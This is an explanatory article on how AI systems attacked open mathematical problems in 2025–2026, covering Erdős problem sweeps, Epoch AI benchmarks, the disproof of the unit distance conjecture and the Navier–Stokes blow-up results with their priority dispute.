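Google DeepMind did so in December 2025. Over one week it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia included a verifier that read its own proofs in ordinary language and threw out the unconvincing ones. Even so, 212 answers survived, and a team of mathematicians had to grade them. Twelve were too ambiguous to mark, often because the question itself was open-ended. This is what Feng and colleagues found in the other 200:

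| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

The mistakes in the middle row were unexpected, and Lean could not have caught them. Some problems were too easy as stated because a condition had been lost in copying or Erdős himself had left it out. More often, a technical term had two legitimate meanings, and Aletheia chose the wrong one because nobody had given it the site's conventions.

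Of the 13 answers to the intended problem, five pointed to a published solution. Aletheia had apparently worked out another three itself, but people then found older proofs. Feng and colleagues found no sign of copying in its recorded reasoning, though a model may reproduce something from its training data without attribution, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The other five results seemed new, but three of them settled only part of a problem. The team had counted nine seemingly new results before it searched the literature thoroughly, which took longer than any other step. *Quanta Magazine* later gave the final split as four new solutions and nine old ones.

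Between 0.5 and 1 percent of the problems yielded something new. The team's own experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper alone, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. They rated Problem 1051 highest, as slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest. People working with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think later generalised its solution into a paper.

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that an agent had autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent worked in Lean throughout and attempted every statement from the catalogue that volunteers and DeepMind staff had formalized by then. If the reported cost applies to every problem attempted, then at $300 per problem each success cost about $12,000.

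The count of nine successes is also a little high. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the nine formal statements belong to seven problems, some of which have several parts. The agent had resolved four of the seven beyond dispute. Whether it had resolved a fifth depended on which meaning of "density" one chose. It had settled two of the three parts of the sixth, and only a variant of the seventh.

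### Tao's list and its warnings

Tao started a public page in January 2026 to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It sorts the contributions by kind, so that a literature search does not count as a proof. People quoted totals from the page despite these categories and its warnings that the problems differ hugely in difficulty and that their open status is provisional.

He made the general case in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, and Adamczewski and Bloom summarise it. Companies and enthusiasts announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Outsiders cannot tell how much a mathematically trained user steered the model, since the prompts are rarely public. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, which may have contained anything from the complete proof to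 a technique that needed only a small adjustment.

Early attempts to account for unreported failures found low success rates. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, in which 1 to 2 percent succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. A count of solved problems shows neither the failure rate nor the difficulty of the problems, and it gives a forgotten exercise the same weight as a question that a field has worked on for decades.

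### Epoch AI's unsolved problems

In January 2026 Epoch AI tried to fix the weights beforehand. It asked mathematicians for problems from their own research that they and others had failed to solve, and had them rate how much a solution would matter. The pilot set, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced under the name Open Problems, had 14 entries in four tiers:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Construct graphs that establish a lower bound for a certain Ramsey number |
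| Solid result | Construct surfaces of a special kind, in arithmetic where 3 counts as 0, with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | Find an algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing of a knot can untie it |

For each problem, contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. The guesses ran from one week to ten years. Epoch AI listed in advance the circumstances that would make a solution less impressive, such as an overlooked earlier result or a month of brute-force searching on a supercomputer.

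The set includes only problems whose answers a computer can check, which leaves out most of mathematics. A program can test whether a given polynomial has the right symmetries, but it cannot check a prose proof that no such polynomial exists. Some of the problems may have no solution of the required form.

In first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-up versions with known answers, but they showed little promise on the open problems and sometimes gave up once they recognised them. By the summer the set had grown to 50 problems and AI systems had solved three, mostly among the less interesting ones, according to a reply to readers in the newsletter Understanding AI. In July, Epoch AI noted in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. No model had yet built a new theory to solve a problem.

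Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026, replacing the checkable objects with Lean proofs. Bloom had earlier criticised people for treating his catalogue as a benchmark, because so many of the problems were obscure. For this test he picked what he considered the most difficult and interesting ones. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The list has 68 conjectures, including the sunflower conjecture and the Erdős–Straus conjecture on writing 4/n as a sum of three unit fractions. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

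Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Four of the five models in the first round scored zero, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3 percent. It also solved a third, Problem 1, but Epoch AI did not count it because the attempt cost $405, over the limit.

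Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best known construction, it was about 0.22 × 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

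With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, the model solved two more. One was the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, Problem 548. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree with k points. For k = 4, three separate triangles have nine points and nine links, which is exactly the limit, and contain no tree with four points.

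Bloom describes the proof as surprisingly short and elegant. List the points of the network in some order and pick a later point that has a link to the first one. If the network has m links, the number of ways to do both is 2m(n − 1)!. An argument by induction shows that in a network without the tree in question this number is at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

```
2m (n − 1)!  ≤  (k − 2) n!,   which gives   m ≤ (k − 2)n / 2
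```

and any network with more links must contain the tree. Many people had proved special cases over six decades, and one standard collection of Erdős's graph problems called the conjecture among the most tantalising in its area.

### How 3 percent fits with the famous results

GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 conjectures in the scored run, but either solution would have been news. At $300 an attempt, the run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. If Epoch AI had published only the solutions, as a company might, readers would not have known the success rate. Noam Brown of OpenAI has acknowledged that the company tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many.

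The success rates in the various sweeps look similar, but the percentages hardly show the progress because the problems differed in difficulty. Aletheia found something new on fewer than 1 percent of a list full of neglected questions. Nine months later, a model solved 3 percent of a list from which Bloom had removed the easy problems.

The $300 limit also matters because two of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions cost more than that. It solved the Erdős–Sós conjecture for $363 and Problem 571, which Bloom considers the hardest of the five, for $617, each in one of three attempts. But more money did not help on every problem. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, and 172 of them, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, produced nothing. Others soon solved more of the list. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's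 *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

Finally, the test requires a proof in Lean, and writing one can be far more work than finding the argument. If the proof relies on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacks, the model has to prove that theorem too, within the same budget. The unit distance conjecture, Problem 90 in Bloom's catalogue, is an extreme case. OpenAI's disproof was 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

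## The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems. AI systems had already solved many of the easier Erdős problems, and some people had concluded that all of Erdős's questions were trivial problems that nobody had tried. Bloom recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that he wrote the list to correct this view, and that he expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the ten on 20 May.

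### The problem Erdős posed in 1946

How many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points with unit spacing has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has more. In a 3-by-3 grid, each of the three rows and three columns contains two pairs, which makes 12. A k-by-k grid has 2k(k − 1) pairs, or about 2n when the grid is large.

Erdős did better by counting pairs at a longer distance and then shrinking the whole grid until that distance became the unit. Moving one step along and two steps up covers a distance of √5, because 1² + 2² = 5. There are eight moves of this length, against four of length 1, so each point far from the edge has twice as many partners. In a 3-by-3 grid most of these moves lead off the edge, and only 8 pairs remain. A 5-by-5 grid already has 48 pairs at distance √5, against 40 at distance 1. In very large grids, suitable longer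 distances do better still:

| Squared distance | Moves of that length | Pairs in a very large grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 2n |
| 5 | 8 | about 4n |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 16 | about 8n |
| 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | about 16n |

Each new prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 doubles the number of moves but also lengthens them, so the grid has to grow. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances* accounts for both effects and shows that, for some constant c > 0, the best grids have at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but the exponent approaches 1 because log log n grows without limit.

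Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could beat this rate, apart from the value of the constant. In a weaker version he asked only whether the exponent must tend to 1. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved a much weaker bound, that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has improved that exponent since. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who often heard Erdős lecture on the problem, thinks it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it.

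### How the construction beats the grid

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Since δ does not shrink as n grows, both versions of the conjecture are false.

The method comes from algebraic number theory, which studies factorization in number systems larger than the whole numbers. One such system is the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i the square root of −1. They are also the points of the square grid, and the squared distance from a + bi to zero is (a + bi)(a − bi). In this system 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying gives different points at the same distance:

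```
(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i        4² + 7² = 65
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i         8² + 1² = 65
```

With t primes there are 2^t ways to choose. Terence Tao works out the consequences in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. If the primes are of size roughly T, the squared distance is about T^t, and a grid wide enough to contain that distance has about T^t points. Each point then has about 2^t partners at that distance, so the exponent exceeds 1 by about log 2 / log T. This excess depends only on the size of the primes. A larger grid needs more primes, and because the small ones run out, the primes must grow and the excess tends to zero. Repeating a prime hardly helps, because 5^k gives only k + 1 choices, not 2^k.

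The model solved this by keeping the same primes and changing the number system. The degree of a system is the number of whole-number coordinates each element needs, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers. In a suitable system of degree D, each prime splits into D factors that form D/2 pairs, so t primes give 2^(Dt/2) choices. The number of points, n, rises to about T^(Dt/2), and the excess is again log 2 / log T. Increasing D therefore makes n grow while the primes, and so the excess, stay fixed.

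Turning this rough calculation into a proof takes five steps. Write f for half the degree.

1. **Find the number systems.** The proof needs infinitely many, of ever higher degree, in which the same t primes all split completely. The model obtained them from Golod–Shafarevich theory, according to which a certain kind of group with d generators must be infinite if it has at most d²/4 relations. An infinite group here means an endless tower of number systems. Forcing t primes to split adds 3t relations, so the model took t to be about d²/100, which keeps the total below the limit.
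2. **Turn choices into numbers.** In these systems the factors of a prime are "ideals", which multiply as factors should but need not correspond to actual numbers. The ideals fall into h classes, and the quotient of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number α. Of the 2^(tf) possible products, at least 2^(tf)/h must lie in one class. Dividing each resulting α by its complex conjugate gives a number u of absolute value exactly 1. Because h is at most H^f for a constant H, and the model chose enough primes to make 2^t larger than H, the supply of such numbers u still grows exponentially with f.
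3. **Build a high-dimensional grid.** Every number in the system has f complex coordinates, and for each u they all have absolute value 1. Take a shifted copy of the numbers with a certain fixed denominator, and keep those whose coordinates all lie within a distance R of zero. Adding u moves each coordinate by exactly 1, so with R large enough, sufficiently many points land on other points of the set.
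4. **Flatten it.** Keep only the first coordinate of each point, which is a point in the plane. No two points merge, and any two that differed by some u are now one unit apart.
5. **Count.** For constants B and γ that do not depend on f,

```
n ≤ e^(Bf)    and    unit distances ≥ ½ · n · e^(γf/2)
```

The number of points, n, and the number of partners per point are both exponential in f, so each point has at least a fixed power of n partners. For large f, this gives at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ = γ/(4B).

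The model did not calculate δ. Alon and Bloom's group simplified the proof, using the single prime 101, and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10^(−38). With an exponent that small, n would need some 10^37 digits before the extra factor n^δ reached 10. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) sharpened every step and raised the bound to n^1.014, for which an n of 71 digits is enough. By July the record exponent was about 1.0358, according to Tao, and the true exponent lies between that and 4/3.

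### How OpenAI found and checked the proof

OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or directed it at this problem in particular. Another AI system wrote the prompt, which contained definitions of the terms, a request for a complete proof or disproof, and a warning that partial progress would not count. The model's answer, which OpenAI published verbatim, is about three pages long.

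People began to study the answer only after an automated grader reported high confidence in it. Lijie Chen had run the model, and its argument was checked by Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had used ChatGPT the previous October to search for old solutions to Erdős problems. They sent a draft to outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt, whom they asked because he knew Golod–Shafarevich towers. He soon convinced himself that the argument was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine who wrote the companion paper, thinks it helped that the argument was short, since fewer people would have volunteered to check a longer one. The argument was refereed in the traditional way, by specialists who could follow every line.

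It is less clear how the model arrived at the idea, because OpenAI released only an abridged version of its working. The number theorist Arul Shankar noted that most of the working consisted of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many fields until it reached the crucial one, and then it worked methodically. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that the announcement leaves out the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also found that the model's paper failed to credit closely related earlier work.

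### The sum-product conjecture

About a week later, four mathematicians used the same idea against another of Erdős's conjectures, which concerns how many different sums and how many different products can be formed from two members of a set of numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums, the most possible for four numbers, but only 7 products. Erdős conjectured in the 1970s that both counts cannot be low for a large set. If the set has N members, then for every ε > 0 the larger count should exceed N^(2−ε) once N is large enough.

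Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, again work in number systems whose degree d tends to infinity. They multiply every member of one set by every member of another. The first set is a box of points in a high-dimensional grid, which keeps the number of sums low. The second consists of units, numbers whose reciprocals belong to the same system, and these have few different products. The resulting set has at most N²/2^d products. The factor 2^d is constant within any one system, but d grows in proportion to log N across the systems, so 2^d becomes a fixed power of N. The number of unit distances gained a fixed power of N for the same reason. The saving in the exponent is about 0.00000087 in a rough calculation. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers, Erdős's main interest.

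The four wrote that OpenAI's counterexample had inspired them to look again at number systems of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but the other ideas were almost entirely their own. In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reported that an agent built on the same public model had disproved the conjecture without human help. The human disproof had already been public for more than a month, so the agent's result is stronger evidence of how widely available the ability had become than of discovery.

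### July and August 2026

Over the summer, results on named conjectures came almost weekly, often in posts on X. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, gives this chronology for July:

| Announced | Conjecture | Age in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Cycle double cover | 50 | Proved |
| 20 July | Jacobian | 87 | Disproved |
| 23 July | Dinitz–Garg–Goemans | 30 | Disproved |
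| 30 July | Maxwell | 153 | Disproved |

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials. If such a map has a Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space near each point, that is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the conjecture is that another polynomial map can undo it. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who would release the Riemann proof four months later, announced a counterexample found by the model Claude Fable 5 while he watched the football World Cup final. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprints the formula, which sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

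```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this by hand takes a few minutes. Finding the map was harder, and Tao thought it highly unlikely that the model had done so by brute force.

The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans counterexample is also small. Suppose one depot supplies several customers through a network, and a plan splits some deliveries between routes. Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans had proved that each customer's delivery can always be switched to a single route without overloading any link by more than the largest delivery. Goemans conjectured that this could be done without raising the cost. Dmitry Rybin's counterexample has seven locations, nine links and three customers. *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving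 Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified it within about two weeks using the proof assistant Isabelle.

In 1873, James Clerk Maxwell conjectured that the forces from n fixed electric charges cancel out at no more than (n − 1)² points, provided the number of such points is finite. Philip Marathon announced on 30 July that the conjecture was false.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem, and three of the problems were Erdős problems. Another result was that a non-sofic group exists, meaning a system of symmetries that finite rearrangements cannot approximate. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at the prices of its Sol model.

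The estimate works out to $200 per result, but it covers only the problems that the model solved. Epoch AI's September test cost about $10,000 per solution, including the cost of failures.

### Counterexamples and proofs

When OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Timothy Gowers about the unit distance result on a video call, Gowers misheard and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be finished. He was very relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He had assumed a proof would need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

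In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts said that a proof would have been far richer mathematically than the disproof. Bubeck himself said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

But simple luck cannot explain this result, because no single set of points could refute Erdős's conjecture. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, and a larger constant can allow for any one exception. The model had to prove a theorem about infinitely many sets, including the existence of the number systems behind them. A computer could not have found the sets by trying arrangements of points, because they have to be so large before the gain shows. Euler, by contrast, refuted Fermat's claim about primes with one factorization. The Jacobian and Dinitz–Garg–Goemans counterexamples are closer to Euler's, since each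 is a single small object.

The route was also hard to see. According to Bloom, a person would have needed serious time to spend on the problem, a willingness to bet against Erdős, faith in other number systems, and a good knowledge of class field theory. Will Sawin adds that such faith was rare partly because any system of fixed degree gives the same rate as the square grid, so someone who tried a few would see no sign that the choice mattered. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked briefly for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but it seemed daunting and he got nowhere.

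Wood believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. She may be right, but telling them to look for one would have given away a good part of the answer. Gowers tries to measure this by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. For the unit distance problem he suggests a short list: look for a counterexample, generalise the standard construction, and let the degree grow while the primes stay bounded. He suspects that an expert would need many more hints to reconstruct Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a bound for Erdős's related distinct-distances problem. Tao's history of the constructions also suggests that people could have reached the counterexample in natural steps. People later used Anthropic's Mythos model to find a weaker construction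 in which the degree and the number of primes both grow. Tao can easily imagine somebody discovering that one first, as a step from the grid to OpenAI's version.

So the ideas were within reach of existing theory, and the objection is fair as a comment on what geometers learned. A proof would probably have brought new geometric tools, while the disproof leaves a wide gap below the upper bound of n^(4/3). Tao explains that the gap will be hard to close because n^(4/3) is the correct answer when a parabola replaces the unit circle, so any improvement to the bound has to use something special about circles. The objection did not hold for long as a claim about the general limits of AI. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link fails has a collection of loops that together use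 each link exactly twice. The model produced the proof in one hour, although its instructions were to work for at least eight. By December, counterexamples were a minority of AI's results on well-known problems.

### Was it famous enough?

Gowers said the disproof was the first time AI alone had solved a famous open problem, adding "in my mathematical circles at least". He said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the field's most prestigious journal, without hesitation. Litt said the disproof was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. OpenAI claimed it was the first autonomous solution of a prominent problem central to a branch of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

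Gowers's qualification is needed because Shankar and Wood, both accomplished number theorists, had never heard of the problem before they saw the solution. In July, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told *New Scientist* that the Jacobian conjecture was probably the biggest in which AI had played a significant role, which ranks it above the unit distance conjecture. In August, The Decoder reported that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's open problems, and that Astra had failed on the Millennium Prize Problems.

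The unit distance result in May met the milestone if that meant settling a conjecture that specialists had long regarded as central and had tried and failed to settle. The problem was certainly open, the machine supplied the decisive ideas, and within days experts had checked, understood and shortened the proof. If the milestone required a conjecture that every mathematician knows, the Jacobian conjecture has a better claim. If it required a Millennium Prize Problem, it was not met until September.

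## The Navier–Stokes problem, September and November 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. They treat the fluid as a continuous substance, without regard to its molecules, and apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every small parcel of it. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u  =  −∇p + ν∆u + f
div u  =  0
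```

where u is the velocity and p the pressure at each point and time. The terms have the following meanings:

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the further change a parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the flow is different.
- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- ν∆u is friction between neighbouring parts of the fluid, which evens out differences in velocity. The number ν is the viscosity, high for honey and low for water.
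- f is an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.
- div u = 0 means that as much fluid leaves any region as enters it.

Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

The second term makes the problem difficult because it multiplies the velocity by the velocity's own variation. A simpler equation shows what can go wrong. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, its value at time t is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it has no finite value at t = 1. This is called blow-up in finite time. In a fluid, it means that the highest speed grows without limit as some definite moment approaches. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing the flow, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether it always prevents blow-up in three dimensions. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations would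 stop describing a real fluid at the point of blow-up.

### The four statements

In the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements. "Smooth" means having derivatives of every order, and a periodic flow repeats at regular intervals in each spatial direction.

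| Statement | Setting | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | Periodic flow | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed, if smooth | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts for ever |
| D | Periodic flow | Allowed, if smooth | The same |

Statements A and C could both be true, because a fluid with no external force might always stay smooth even if a carefully chosen force could make it blow up. Fefferman offered the four versions to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the core of the problem.

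OpenAI's result of 8 September proves C and D. It shows that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region, that sets a fluid moving from rest and makes its speed unbounded at time 1, while its total energy stays bounded. This left A and B open. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a result that uses no outside force and disproves both A and B. It also proves C and D again, since the force in those statements may be zero.

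The same people produced three results on the Euler equations. The problems about these equations are not on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list, but Fefferman describes them as just as open and very important.

| Released | By | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Smooth |
| September | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
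| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

### Adding ever finer waves

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A singularity is the point where a solution blows up. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions and found strong signs of a singularity. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved that a singularity does form in such a fluid. Most groups continued to use heavy computation and no outside force.

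Luis Martínez-Zoroa went another way in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised. The two worked by hand and let the force do part of the job. "I don't use AI: I have Luis," Córdoba likes to joke. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, outlined their method, which builds the flow in layers:

1. Start with a smooth flow that solves the equations with some smooth force.
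2. Add a faint wave with a much shorter wavelength. The existing flow amplifies the wave exponentially, while the wave hardly affects the existing flow.
3. Time the wave so that it takes over shortly before the intended moment of blow-up.
4. The combined flow no longer quite solves the equations with the old force. Add the small discrepancy to the force.
5. Treat the combined flow as the new starting point, add a still finer wave, and repeat without end.

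In the limit the flow becomes singular. Whether the force stays smooth depends on how small the discrepancies are. If a wave has wavelength 1/λ, taking a derivative multiplies the wave's contribution to the force by about λ. If the discrepancies have size 1/λ³, the contributions to the force's first two derivatives shrink from one layer to the next, but the contributions to the third do not, so the force is not smooth. For the force to be smooth, the discrepancies must shrink faster than every power of 1/λ.

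By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved finite-time blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force. With Fan Zheng, they then proved it for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes the force in that result as having only slightly more than one well-behaved derivative in space. Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force completely smooth for the Euler equations and for two simpler models. One of these models describes fluid seeping through a porous material, and in a paper on it Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu present their work as an extension of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. On the evening of 7 September, Tao published his opinion that the same approach could very likely be extended to Navier–Stokes in the near future. OpenAI announced its proof the next morning.

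### OpenAI's vortex

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts with a flow and defines the force as the amount by which that flow fails to satisfy the equations without one. Any flow satisfies the equations with a force defined this way, so the difficulty is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force and all its derivatives stay finite.

The flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals inwards and escapes upwards and downwards along the axis. If τ is the time left before blow-up and h is a fixed positive number below 1/100, its core changes at these rates:

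```
radius   ~  τ^(1/2)
length   ~  τ^(1/2 − h)
speed    ~  τ^(−1/2 − h)
energy   ~  speed² × radius² × length  =  τ^(1/2 − 3h)
```

When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times thinner and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Its energy still falls by a factor of nearly ten, because so little fluid is moving at that speed. OpenAI compares the lengthening core to spaghetti, but the lengthening is extremely slow. The time left must shrink by a factor of more than 2^100 before the ratio of length to radius doubles. The small value of h is still essential, because it lets rotation slowly strengthen relative to friction as the core contracts.

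The vortex has to join a calmer flow outside it, which leaves an imbalance of momentum. An outside force that corrected this imbalance would become infinite at the moment of blow-up. OpenAI's construction instead corrects it with rings of small waves inside the fluid. An exponentially small outside force starts each wave, and the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of the vortex makes the wave grow.

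These waves can move momentum even though their velocities average to zero. Fluid moving outwards carries a surplus of spin, and fluid moving inwards carries a deficit. The outward velocity and the surplus each average to zero around the ring, but their product has a positive average, just as (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1) both equal 1. Angular momentum therefore flows steadily outwards. The waves carry momentum along the axis in the same way, and two families of them in the right proportions cancel the infinite part of the imbalance. Eventually the vortex winds each wave so tight that viscosity damps it, and finer waves replace it closer to the moment of blow-up. Further corrections leave only a smooth force.

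The construction clearly draws on the earlier programme, again using amplified waves on ever finer scales and putting what remains into the force. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the strategy "closely related" to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. In the original method, each wave becomes the next layer of the flow, and the endless series of layers produces the singularity. But here the contracting vortex itself becomes singular, and the waves offset the imbalance it leaves in the equations.

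### 10,000 agents and 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all the open prize problems and a few other important questions. OpenAI ran many copies of the model, or agents, which could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

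People assigned statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and included easier problems as a test. Nearly 100 agents answered one of these, the Euler question without an outside force, in about 50 hours, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Later it also used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof, which had roughly 10,000 agents working at once, received this kind of guidance.

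The proof was complete on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version, which does not match the written proof exactly. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes), or about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The rest of the effort, including the Euler proof and the other Millennium problems, used another 170 billion tokens.

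OpenAI's description contains no mathematical idea that came from a person, and the company says that its follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. But people made several important decisions. They put the model on this problem because of a rumour, concentrated on it because of the Euler result, and spread good ideas between groups that might otherwise have missed them. The unit distance conjecture took far less direction, since one automatically written prompt was enough. According to the European Mathematical Society, the paper itself acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

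### The dispute over priority

The rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and it was wrong. They had solved the forced Euler problem, not a Millennium problem. Both sides have published accounts that agree on most of the dates.

| Date | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blow-up for Euler with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and starts its effort |
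| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | The mathematician asks for details, to avoid competing, and offers computing power |
| 5 September | | Its agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
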